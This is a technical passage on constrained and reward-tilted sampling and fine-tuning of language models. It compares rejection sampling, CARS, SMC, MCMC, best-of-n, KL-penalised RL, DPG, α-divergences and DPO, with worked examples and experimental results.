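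In the example with two openings, half of all first drafts fail. If the first draft begins with X, the tree then excludes the banned word after X, which removes 0.45 of the total probability. The next draft passes with probability 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91. Once a draft has also begun with Y, every later draft passes, and 10% of them begin with X. Removing dead ends scales the probabilities of all remaining texts by the same factor, so accepted texts follow the filtered model's distribution from the first draw.

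ASAp keeps a similar record but combines it with token blocking. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for *grammar-aligned decoding*, which means sampling from the base model conditioned on a grammar. ASAp starts with an estimate of 1 for every W and lowers the estimates as it finds invalid continuations. Because it outputs every draft, its early samples are biased. In the example, the first draft begins with X half of the time. If it begins with Y, the estimate for Y falls to 0.9 while the one for X stays at 1. The next draft then begins with X with probability 0.53, which is further from the correct 0.1.

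ASAp eventually converges, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before excluding it, and that the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. On the SQLite scripts, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain blocking.

In several tests by Parys and colleagues, CARS needed far fewer drafts than plain rejection. CARS took 440 drafts to get 100 valid XML files from a model whose prompt didn't include the grammar, while plain rejection hadn't produced 100 after 2,000. For 100 valid molecules written as text, CARS took 183 drafts and plain rejection took 793. Much of the gain comes from ruling out invalid early tokens. In one program-writing task, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 28% of its first-token probability to a command that could not begin a solution,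 and one query to the grammar excluded all but one of the 128,256 possible first tokens.

CARS requires a checker that can judge unfinished text. At positions where the checker can't do this, CARS can skip the check and remain exact, but it rules out less invalid text. It also works poorly when violations come late and in many unrelated forms. If the 20th token must be a particular word, for example, each failed draft rules out only one of the many possible 19-token beginnings. On one set of SQLite scripts, CARS failed to produce 100 valid samples in 2,000 drafts.

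### Developing many drafts together

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) spreads a fixed amount of computation over several unfinished texts, called particles. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it as a way to control language models at about the cost of beam search, an older method that also develops several drafts at once. It repeats three steps:

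1. Extend each particle by one token, usually with token blocking.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by a correction for the way one chose the token. With a hard rule and blocking, the correction is α, the total probability of the permitted tokens.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that promising texts get copied and unpromising ones disappear.

Multiplying by α undoes the division that blocking performs. In the example, a particle that began with X gets a weight of 0.1 and one that began with Y gets 0.9. With a single particle, SMC is the same as blocking because there are no other weights to compare. If we pick one particle at the end in proportion to its weight, the probability that its text begins with X is 0.30 with two particles and 0.118 with ten, and it approaches the correct 0.1 as the number of particles grows.

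The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as running an unfinished program on a test case. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) applied such checks to data-science code, database queries, planning goals and molecules in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. SMC did better than methods that apply the constraints only to finished texts, while using a fifth to a tenth as many particles. Small open models with SMC also outperformed models more than eight times larger. The methods whose outputs were closest to the target in estimated KL divergence performed best, which suggests that accurate sampling itself helped with these tasks.

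SMC has two practical weaknesses. Copied particles start with the same text, so ten particles from one run usually vary less than ten independent samples. Nothing in the method shows how many particles are enough, as Parys and colleagues object.

Better estimates of how a text will continue reduce the number of particles needed. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that, given an estimate of how much target probability belongs to texts starting with each prefix, choosing tokens in proportion to that estimate keeps the weights as even as possible at each step. Dang and colleagues get such an estimate by training a *hidden Markov model*, a much simpler model with a limited number of internal states, to imitate the language model. They then combine it with an automaton for the rule to compute how likely each token is to lead to an allowed text. On function calls,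 database queries and sentences with required keywords, their method approached the target distribution with significantly fewer particles than plain blocking.

For graded rewards, *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) studies SMC with reward models that score unfinished reasoning. The ideal score is the expected future weight, which satisfies a simple recursion:

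W(s) = Σ a(t|s) · W(st).

The value of a prefix equals the average value of the prefixes that extend it by one token. One can train a network to satisfy this equation, but Loula and colleagues warn that such training takes a lot of compute and is specific to one problem. With an inaccurate estimate of the value, SMC needs more particles but still converges, provided the final weights use the true reward and the estimate is never zero where the target isn't. If one instead uses the estimate to steer a single draft without weights, its errors affect the output uncorrected.

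### Revising one draft

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) starts with one complete text and changes it step by step. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generate the first text with token blocking, then repeatedly cut the current text at a random point and write a new ending, again with blocking. The *Metropolis–Hastings rule* decides whether the new text y′ replaces the old text y. The probability of accepting it is

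min(1, p(y′) · q(y|y′) / (p(y) · q(y′|y))),

where p is the target and q(y′|y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. Z appears in both p(y′) and p(y) and cancels out, so one needs only base probabilities and the probabilities of the proposals.

Suppose each proposal in the example is a whole new text, so blocking proposes both openings equally often. A change from X to Y always succeeds, and a change from Y to X succeeds with probability 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. The probability of the text that begins with X falls from 0.5 to 0.28 after one step, 0.107 after five and 0.1001 after ten. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that every text in the chain is valid, and that the total variation distance from the target shrinks towards zero as long as the method sometimes rewrites the text from the beginning. As with SMC, one doesn't know in advance how many steps are enough.

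Some methods that revise text step by step do not approach the intended target distribution. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2024) explain that the Markov chain must be able to reach every text, and that once its samples follow the target distribution, further steps must preserve that distribution. COLD and MuCoLa, two earlier methods that treat words as points in a continuous space, violate the second condition. Du and colleagues found that samplers satisfying both conditions generally produced more fluent text and met the control objectives better.

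Parys and colleagues compared the main methods on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to turn into database queries. They ran an SMC variant with ten particles and an MCMC chain for ten steps.

| Method | Drafts per question | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Token blocking | 1.00 | 52.5% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| SMC | 10 | 56.7% |
| MCMC | 10 | 56.9% |

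CARS and rejection sampling draw from the same distribution, so the difference in their accuracy is due to chance. The model already wrote valid queries about half the time, which favours these two methods.

### What blocking costs in accuracy

Blocking lowered performance by about five percentage points on these queries, but Reddy and colleagues report much larger losses on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters using an ordinary prompt, a prompt that described a JSON format, and the JSON prompt plus blocking. The largest model's accuracy was 76.0% with the ordinary prompt, 70.8% with the JSON prompt, and 47.6% when blocking was added. Across the six models, describing the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and blocking lowered it by a further 9 to 28.

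Reddy and colleagues attribute the second loss to rescaling when the model gives little probability to valid tokens, but at least part of it may come from the model being unable to write out its working. In an example they print, the format has room only for the final answer. A model that is only told about the format can still write out its working first, while blocking invalid tokens forces it to answer at once.

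Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that most reported losses come from unequal comparisons of this kind. They tested eleven open models, keeping the prompt and expected format the same with and without blocking. In one test, a model reasoned freely about a word puzzle, and a second model then extracted the answer from that reasoning. Blocking invalid answers in the second step raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of the six models that did the reasoning. Some of that gain comes from formatting alone, because the test counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong.

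They also prove that blocking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the reasoning is fixed and the rule allows that answer. Blocking divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1, which can't make it smaller. If the rule also restricts the reasoning, blocking can raise or lower the probability of the correct answer.

This proof is compatible with the distortion because it compares blocking with the base model, not with the filtered model. Suppose the harmless text beginning with Y is the correct answer. Its probability is 0.45 in the base model, 0.5 with blocking and 0.9 in the filtered model, so blocking helps, but much less than exact sampling from the filtered model would. If the text beginning with X is correct instead, the probabilities are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1, and the distortion makes the correct answer more likely than exact sampling would.

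Both groups find that it helps to let a model reason before restricting its output. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unrestricted draft, then add the draft to the prompt and generate the formatted answer with blocking. The draft makes the required brackets and field names likely, so blocking changes little. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On MATH500, the largest model improved from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the 76.0% it reached without a required format.

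### Best-of-n selection

When the reward is available only for finished texts, a common method is *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no β and works with any scorer. Its distribution is similar to a tilted one but generally not identical. The table below shows best-of-4 for the five replies, with ties broken at random, next to the tilted distribution that has the same average reward.

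| Reply | Reward | Base model | Best of 4 | Tilted, β ≈ 1.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.420 |
| B | 1 | 0.22 | 0.326 | 0.202 |
| C | 1 | 0.18 | 0.267 | 0.165 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.107 |
| E | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.107 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| KL from base model | | 0 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If A's reward fell from 3 to 1.1, the best-of-4 column would stay the same, but the tilted distribution would give A much less probability. Best-of-4 also nearly eliminates D and E, because they win only when all four draws are bad. For the same average reward, the tilted distribution always has a lower KL divergence.

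When the reward is either 1 or 0, best-of-n samples exactly from a tilted distribution, because it raises the probability of every allowed output by one factor and lowers that of every forbidden output by another. The validity of this distribution is 1 − (1 − Z)^n. For the banned-word rule and n = 4, this is 94%, which corresponds to β ≈ 0.37. Best-of-n is then equivalent to rejection sampling that stops after n attempts and returns a forbidden output if all of them fail.

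For any reward, the divergence from the base model has an upper bound:

KL(best-of-n‖a) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation replaces each output's reward with its rank u, the share of base-model outputs that score lower. If there are no ties, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 under the base model. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. If there are ties, attaching a random number to each output breaks them. The formula then holds exactly for outputs together with their numbers, and ignoring the numbers can only reduce the divergence. For n = 4, the bound is 0.64, slightly above the 0.53 in the table.

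The bound grows slowly, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 3.6 at n = 100. Reaching a KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 draws, so best-of-n can't replace a very strong tilt. But the slow growth also limits the damage from a faulty scorer, because selection makes any output at most n times as likely as before. For example, the one-in-a-billion garbled string that dominated the tilted distribution at β = 1 would appear at most once in ten million outputs under best-of-100.

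To sample from the tilted distribution itself, one can pick one of the n outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always taking the best. The distribution of the chosen output approaches the exact target as n grows, but the garbled string also returns once n is large enough for the samples to include it.

### Choosing a method

The acceptance rate is the first thing to measure, and a few hundred samples from the base model are usually enough to show whether rejection sampling is practical. At a 5% acceptance rate, it takes 20 samples on average to get one that passes, and 90 to be 99% sure of getting at least one. Generating them in parallel keeps the wait short, so at such rates there is little reason to use a method that distorts the distribution.

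At lower acceptance rates, the choice depends on whether the rule can judge unfinished text. For a grammar or a list of banned words, which can, CARS is the natural next step, especially when one needs many outputs for the same prompt and can reuse the same tree. If CARS still produces almost nothing, SMC and MCMC give valid but approximate samples within a fixed budget. One can then double the number of particles or steps and see whether the outputs' statistics change. Describing the format in the prompt may also help by raising the acceptance rate, but it changes the base distribution and therefore the target.

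A classifier for insults or a check of a final answer usually needs the whole text, so token blocking and CARS can't use it. Rejection sampling and best-of-n can use it. SMC becomes worthwhile if the result can be estimated from unfinished text. For a graded reward, rejection sampling is suitable when β is large and the reward's upper limit is known. Best-of-n is easier when the exact strength of the reward's influence doesn't matter.

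Token blocking is still a sensible choice for a single record that another program has to read, preferably after the model has drafted an answer without constraints. It is a worse choice when varied outputs matter. In *fuzzing*, developers look for bugs by running a program on many generated inputs, and more varied inputs reach more of its code. Parys and colleagues reached about 7,985 lines of code when they used XML files from CARS as starting inputs, compared with 7,965 for MCMC and 7,115 for token blocking.

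All these methods require extra computation for every output. At an acceptance rate of 5%, a million outputs take 20 million drafts. Training a model towards the target once can take less compute at that volume, though the trained model will only approximate the target.

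## Training a model to match the target

To train a model towards a target p, we start with a copy of the base model, π, and adjust its parameters to reduce some measure of its distance from p. If π could match p exactly, every measure below would have the same optimum, because each is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the choice of measure still matters. The network may be unable to represent p, in which case the closest model depends on the measure. Some measures also make it easier for gradient descent to find a good solution.

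### What each direction asks for

Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages log(π/p) over the trained model's outputs. It is high when the model often writes outputs that are rare in the target. An output the model never writes adds nothing to the average, however common it is in the target.

Forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages log(p/π) over the target's outputs, so it is high when the model almost never writes something that the target contains. Giving probability to outputs outside the target raises forward KL only because it leaves less probability for the target's outputs.

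Suppose the target is a distribution over letters, and in 98% of them the greeting and closing are either both formal or both informal. Suppose also that the trained model can only choose the closing independently of the greeting.

| Greeting and closing | Target | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| Both informal | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
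| Formal, then informal | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Informal, then formal | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |

The model with the lowest forward KL writes both kinds of letter, but half of its letters mix the two styles. The model with the lowest reverse KL mixes styles in only 5% of letters, but only about one in 1,700 of its letters is fully informal. Swapping the two styles gives a model that is nearly always informal and has an equally low reverse KL. Real language models can remember a greeting, but they may not be able to keep track of everything that makes a long proof valid.

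Researchers usually call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition does not carry over simply to reinforcement learning, where swapping the arguments of the KL penalty also changes the target. The intuition also applies only when the model does not match the target exactly. A model that remembered its greeting would write both kinds of letter equally often if it minimized either divergence.

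### Policy gradient with a KL penalty

The section on rewards showed that average reward minus the KL penalty equals β · [log Z − KL(π‖p)], where p is the tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore minimises reverse KL to the tilted distribution. Its gradient is

∇J_β = E_π[ (r(y) − β log(π(y)/a(y)) − B) · ∇log π(y) ],

where E_π is an average over the model's own outputs and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make y more likely. B is a *baseline*, a number that does not depend on y. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged but reduces the noise. Each training step has four parts:

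1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current model.
2. Subtract β log(π(y)/a(y)) from each output's reward.
3. Subtract the baseline, usually an estimate of the average adjusted reward.
4. Make outputs with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

In the support assistant example with β = 1, π starts equal to a, so the penalty is initially zero. The average reward is 0.70, so each sample of A has a weight of +2.3, each B or C has +0.3, and each D or E has −0.7. At the tilted distribution, all five replies have the same adjusted reward, so every sample has a weight of zero and training stops.

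*Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO) and GRPO build on this gradient and limit how much one update can change a token's probability. PPO usually estimates B with a second network, and GRPO uses the average reward of the outputs for the same prompt. Sinha and colleagues say the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. Tuning β means choosing which tilted distribution to approximate.

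The same approach fails for a filtered model p*, because KL(π‖p*) is infinite for a model π with full support. The adjusted reward would contain log p*(y), which is minus infinity for any forbidden output. Reinforcement learning avoids this by using a tilted distribution with a small β as the target, but a small β can lead to collapse.

### What the penalty in the code does

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible texts, so training code estimates it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimators. For each sampled token, let ρ be its base-model probability divided by its trained-model probability. The estimators add up the following terms over the tokens:

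K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

If the base model gives a token probability 0.2 and the trained model gives it 0.4, K1 is 0.69 and K3 is 0.19. If the probabilities are swapped, K1 is −0.69 and K3 is 0.31. Both estimators average to the true KL divergence, but K3 is never negative and usually varies less.

A correct estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a correct gradient. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations:

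| Estimator | Position | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Correct for forward KL at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no effect on average because its expected gradient is zero. That gradient is the average of ∇log π(y) under π, which equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The term adds noise but doesn't keep the model near the base model.

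GRPO popularized using K3 in the loss. The gradient of K3 contains −ρ · ∇log π for each token, and averaging this term over tokens sampled from the trained model gives the gradient of KL(a‖π) for the next token. GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of KL(a‖π), not that of the reverse KL in its stated objective. For one-token answers, GRPO's optimum is the β · a(y)/(λ − r(y)) distribution from the section on rewards, not the tilted distribution.

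Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than using K3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%. They measured accuracy, not distance from the tilted distribution, but the algebra also favours K1 in the reward for matching that distribution. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss also gives a correct gradient, up to a constant factor.

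All of this assumes that the model trains on samples from its current version. Large training runs often use samples from a slightly older version, and then none of the four combinations gives the correct gradient. In such runs, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty.

### Distributional policy gradient

*Distributional policy gradient* (DPG) minimises forward KL, which stays finite for a filtered model. Reducing KL(p‖π) means raising the average of log π(y) under the target. Sampling from the target is the difficulty that training is meant to solve, so DPG samples from the current model and corrects with an *importance weight*, p(y)/π(y):

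−∇KL(p‖π) = E_p[ ∇log π(y) ] = E_π[ (p(y)/π(y)) · ∇log π(y) ].

The weights average 1 under π, so 1 is a natural baseline, and p(y)/π(y) − 1 takes the place of the reward.

Suppose training has gone wrong and the support assistant now gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, while the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. DPG's weights minus 1 are 3.0 for A, −0.51 for B and 6.2 for C, so training raises the probabilities of A and C and lowers that of B. Plain reinforcement learning with the rule as reward gives all three replies the same reward, so it doesn't push A and C back up.

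The weight in DPG contains p(y) = a(y)·v(y)/Z, so computing it requires Z. One can estimate Z by averaging a(y)·v(y)/q(y) over samples from any distribution q that covers the target. If q is the base model, this average is the acceptance rate. With a single prompt, an error in Z only changes the size of the steps, and Khalifa and colleagues leave Z out of the update. With many prompts, leaving Z out would make the updates for a prompt with a 50% acceptance rate 50 times as large as those for a prompt with a 1% acceptance rate.

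Training is also difficult when the rule requires a rare word such as "Wikileaks", because almost every sample has a weight of zero at first. Khalifa and colleagues therefore draw samples from a separate model q, which starts as the base model. Whenever they estimate that the model being trained is closer to the target than q is, they replace q with that model. This makes samples that satisfy the rule more common as training proceeds.

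The weights can also be very uneven. If the model gives C a probability of 0.001, C appears about once in a thousand samples, with a weight of 360. DPG is similar to ordinary policy gradients, so Korbak borrows baselines from them to reduce the resulting noise.

### Other measures of distance

Go and colleagues extend DPG to any *f-divergence*. Such a divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(π(y)/p(y)) under the target, with an extra term for outputs that the target excludes. They prove that

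∇D_f(π‖p) = E_π[ f′(π(y)/p(y)) · ∇log π(y) ],

where f′ is the derivative of f. Training therefore looks like ordinary reinforcement learning with −f′(π(y)/p(y)) as a reward that changes as the model changes.

| Measure | Reward for output y | If the target excludes y |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | p/π | 0 |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) − 1 | Minus infinity |
| Total variation | 0.5 if π < p, −0.5 if π > p | −0.5 |
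| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + p/π) − log 2 | −log 2 |

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* adds the KL divergences of both distributions from their average. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty never has to estimate Z because, as the reverse KL row of the table shows, Z only adds the same constant to every reward for a prompt, and the baseline removes that constant.

Go and colleagues compared the four measures on thirteen tasks, including required words, gender balance, factual summaries and code that compiles. No measure was best on all of them. Jensen–Shannon often gave a good compromise and frequently beat training on forward KL, sometimes even when they measured the result by forward KL. This is likely because training on forward KL is noisier. A weight of 360 gives a reward of 360 under forward KL but 5.2 under Jensen–Shannon. Their models had between 127 million and 1.5 billion parameters,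 very small by current standards, though the differences persisted as size increased.

Kruszewski and colleagues use the *α-divergences*, a family with a dial α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. Their method, α-DPG, rewards each output with

min( (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, 10 ).

In the example above, C has a weight of 7.2. Its reward is 6.2 at α = 0, 1.7 at α = 0.5 and 0.02 at α = 0.99, while a forbidden reply gets −1 at every setting. So when α is close to 1, all allowed replies get almost the same reward, as they do in plain reinforcement learning on the rule.

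Kruszewski and colleagues also prove that the α-divergence from a filtered model splits into a part for breaking the rule and a part for getting the proportions wrong. If the trained model has validity μ, and π_v is the trained model after filtering, then for α between 0 and 1

D_α(π‖p*) = (1 − μ^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ^α · D_α(π_v‖p*).

As α approaches 0, this becomes −log μ + KL(p*‖π_v). As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit while the second stays finite, so the total depends almost entirely on validity. The table compares two support assistants. One keeps the base model's proportions among allowed replies but breaks the rule 20% of the time. The other breaks it 1% of the time and nearly always gives B.

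| Probabilities of A, B, C, D, E | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16, 0.352, 0.288, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 2.02 | 20.0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 1.54 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.71 |

The varied assistant is closer to the target at low α, and the repetitive one at high α. At α = 0, raising validity from 80% to 99% without changing the proportions would reduce the divergence by only 0.21, which helps explain why models trained on forward KL often keep breaking the rule.

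### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

The simplest way to minimise forward KL is to draw texts from the base model, discard those that break the rule and train the model to predict the rest. The remaining texts are exact samples from the filtered model, so they need no weights. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this is DPG with all samples drawn from the base model. For a tilted target, one can keep every sample and weight it by exp(r(y)/β).

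DPG wastes fewer samples than this method because it draws them from a model that improves during training. It also keeps drawing new samples, which matters because a model trained on a fixed set can memorise it. Khalifa and colleagues saw such memorisation when they trained GPT-2 on texts containing "amazing".

Huang and colleagues compare the gradient noise of the two KL directions when the target is another model, called the teacher. If the trained model already matches the teacher, training on the teacher's texts still pushes the model towards each text it sees, and these pushes cancel only on average. With reverse KL training on the model's own texts, each push is exactly zero because log(p/π) is zero. But when the two models are far apart, the logarithm can become very large, and reverse KL can have much noisier gradients.

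Huang and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning without a penalty as distribution matching, but with a target that changes as the model trains. With a 1-or-0 reward, the target is the current model's distribution restricted to outputs with reward 1. The forward KL from this target to the current model is −log μ, where μ is the success rate, so minimising it maximises the logarithm of the success rate. This objective is called MaxRL, and ordinary reinforcement learning is a first-order approximation to it. For a given prompt, the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction, but MaxRL divides by the success rate, so it gives hard prompts more weight.

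An ideal update of this kind would preserve the proportions among correct outputs. But if noise makes one correct answer rarer, it also becomes rarer in the next target, and nothing restores its original share. DPG's target stays fixed because it uses the base model's probabilities. Huang and colleagues instead propose a penalty that limits drift among correct outputs but restrains gains in reward less.

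### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid both a separate reward model and the estimate of Z. DPO starts by solving the exponential formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/a(y)) + β log Z.

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. In the logistic model of preferences, this difference determines how often raters prefer one answer. Replacing p with the trained model π gives

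m = β log(π(y₁)/a(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/a(y₂)),

where y₁ is the preferred answer and the predicted probability of that preference is σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). DPO minimises −log σ(m) over a set of recorded comparisons. Each step moves the parameters along

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)],

so it raises the preferred answer relative to the other and has a larger effect when the model predicted the preference badly.

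Replies A and B have rewards of 3 and 1, so raters should prefer A in 88% of comparisons. Training starts at m = 0, where the model predicts 50%. At β = 1, the average loss is lowest at m = 2, where A is 3.36 times as likely as B, the same ratio as in the tilted distribution. If there are enough comparisons to connect all the replies and the model can represent the tilted distribution, that distribution is DPO's optimum.

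With fewer comparisons, DPO can have a different optimum. If every pair compares A with B, the loss determines the ratio of their probabilities but not the total probability of the other three outputs. If A wins every recorded comparison, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so the best solution gives B a probability of zero at any β. DPO therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the ideal case, but on a finite set of pairs it doesn't minimise reverse KL to that target.

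### Seventeen rules for GPT-2

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues compared DPG with three reinforcement learning methods on GPT-2. They ran 17 tests, each with one rule: nine for single words, four for topic lists and four for classifier labels.

They measured variety with *Self-BLEU*. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the model's other outputs as the references, so a high score means that the outputs repeat one another. Self-BLEU-5 counts sequences of up to five words. The results for the "very positive" rule show how the methods differed:

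| Method | Objective | Outputs for "very positive" |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Highest average v(y) | Phrases such as "performance performance performance" |
| REINFORCE with base probabilities | Highest average a(y)·v(y) | One sentence in all 10,000 samples |
| PPO with KL penalty | Highest average v(y) − β · KL(π‖a) | Two sentences in 80% of samples |
| DPG | Lowest KL(p*‖π) | Each printed example appeared once |

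REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient without a penalty. It reached high compliance early in training but moved very far from GPT-2.

The comparison between the second method and DPG is the most informative, because both use the product a(y)·v(y). The second method maximises the product's average, which puts all the probability on the single most likely allowed text. That text was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" DPG instead uses the product to set the relative probabilities of texts.

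Across the 17 tests, DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and had the best variety scores overall. PPO with a KL penalty satisfied the rules slightly more often, but it was less varied and much less stable. A model that often breaks a rule could look varied for that reason alone, so Khalifa and colleagues also compared vocabulary using only texts that satisfied the rule, and DPG still used a wider range of words.

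After 30,000 training steps, DPG's average compliance was still rising but remained below 100%. The comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of the KL divergence's direction, because PPO's objective targets a tilted distribution and DPG's target was the filtered model.

### Theorem proving in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues repeated the comparison in December 2025 with a larger model and the proof checker Lean as the verifier. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which has 7 billion parameters. They kept 200 of 10,000 solvable problems for testing and trained on the rest for 200 steps, with 512 attempted proofs per step.

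They measured success with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 256 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1.2%, pass@16 is 18% and pass@256 is 100%. With 256 attempts per problem, the reported pass@256 is simply the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

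| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Training for pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% |

ReMax, RLOO and GPG are other policy-gradient methods. The GRPO run without a label had no KL penalty. α-DPG aimed at the filtered model with thirteen values of α:

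| α | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.95 | 68.6% | 84.5% |
| 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| 0.98 | 69.8% | 83.5% |
| 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% |
| 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% |
| 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

As α rises, single attempts succeed more often but the model solves fewer problems overall. The model trained with GRPO solved 162 of the 200 problems at least once, compared with 173 for the base model and 177 for α = 0.25. Its proofs were also more uniform. The entropy of the lemmas and theorems used in proofs fell from 4.14 in the base model to 2.60 after GRPO, but only to 3.87 at α = 0.25. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof sixteen times.

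The gap between GRPO and low α is large, but smaller differences may be chance. Each problem counts for half a percentage point of pass@256, and the results fall from 86.0% to 81.5% and then rise to 83.5% as α goes from 0.96 to 0.98. Setting α = 0.25 beats GRPO with a strong KL penalty by only three problems and 1.3 points of pass@1, so an ordinary penalty recovered most of the lost coverage. If that run used GRPO's usual K3 estimator in the loss, its penalty was itself a forward KL at each token.

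None of these models came close to its target. The filtered model is correct every time, and a tilted distribution with β = 0.1 would be correct over 99% of the time even on a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts. The best trained model reached 72%, though on problems it had not trained on. The results therefore show what 200 steps of training produce, which may differ from the optimum of each objective. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually during training to separate the effect of the training path from that of the optimum. If the final model stays more varied than one trained at high α throughout, the path affects the result.

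Capping rewards at 10 also changes the objective at low α. At α = 0, an output that is 100 times too rare gets the same reward as one that is 11 times too rare. Without the cap, training was unstable when α was 0.5 or lower. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

For similar tasks, the best α depends on how many attempts the system will make. With one attempt per problem, GRPO or an α close to 1 is the better choice. With four or more attempts, α = 0.25 beats the version with a bonus for unlikely proofs. By around sixteen attempts, the base model matches or overtakes GRPO.

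## Checking for degeneration and finding its cause

A trained model may satisfy its constraint but repeat itself, or earn a higher reward while its answers get worse. The cause is either that the target distribution is narrow or badly defined, or that the target is fine but the model is far from it.

To find out whether the target distribution or the training is causing the degeneration, one can sample from the target without using the trained model, by rejection sampling for a hard rule or by reweighting a large batch of base-model texts for a reward. If these samples are repetitive or clumsy, the target needs changing. If they are varied and fluent but the trained model's outputs are not, training is the problem. A few hundred target samples are usually enough to show the difference, provided the acceptance rate or the effective sample size is high enough to get them.

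### A strength that amplifies noise

A small β can make a target narrow even when all the outputs are equally good. Suppose ten replies are equally good and equally likely under the base model, but a noisy scorer gives them 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.09. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring reply gets 15% of the target's probability. At β = 0.01 it gets 63%, and at β = 0.001 it gets 99.995%.

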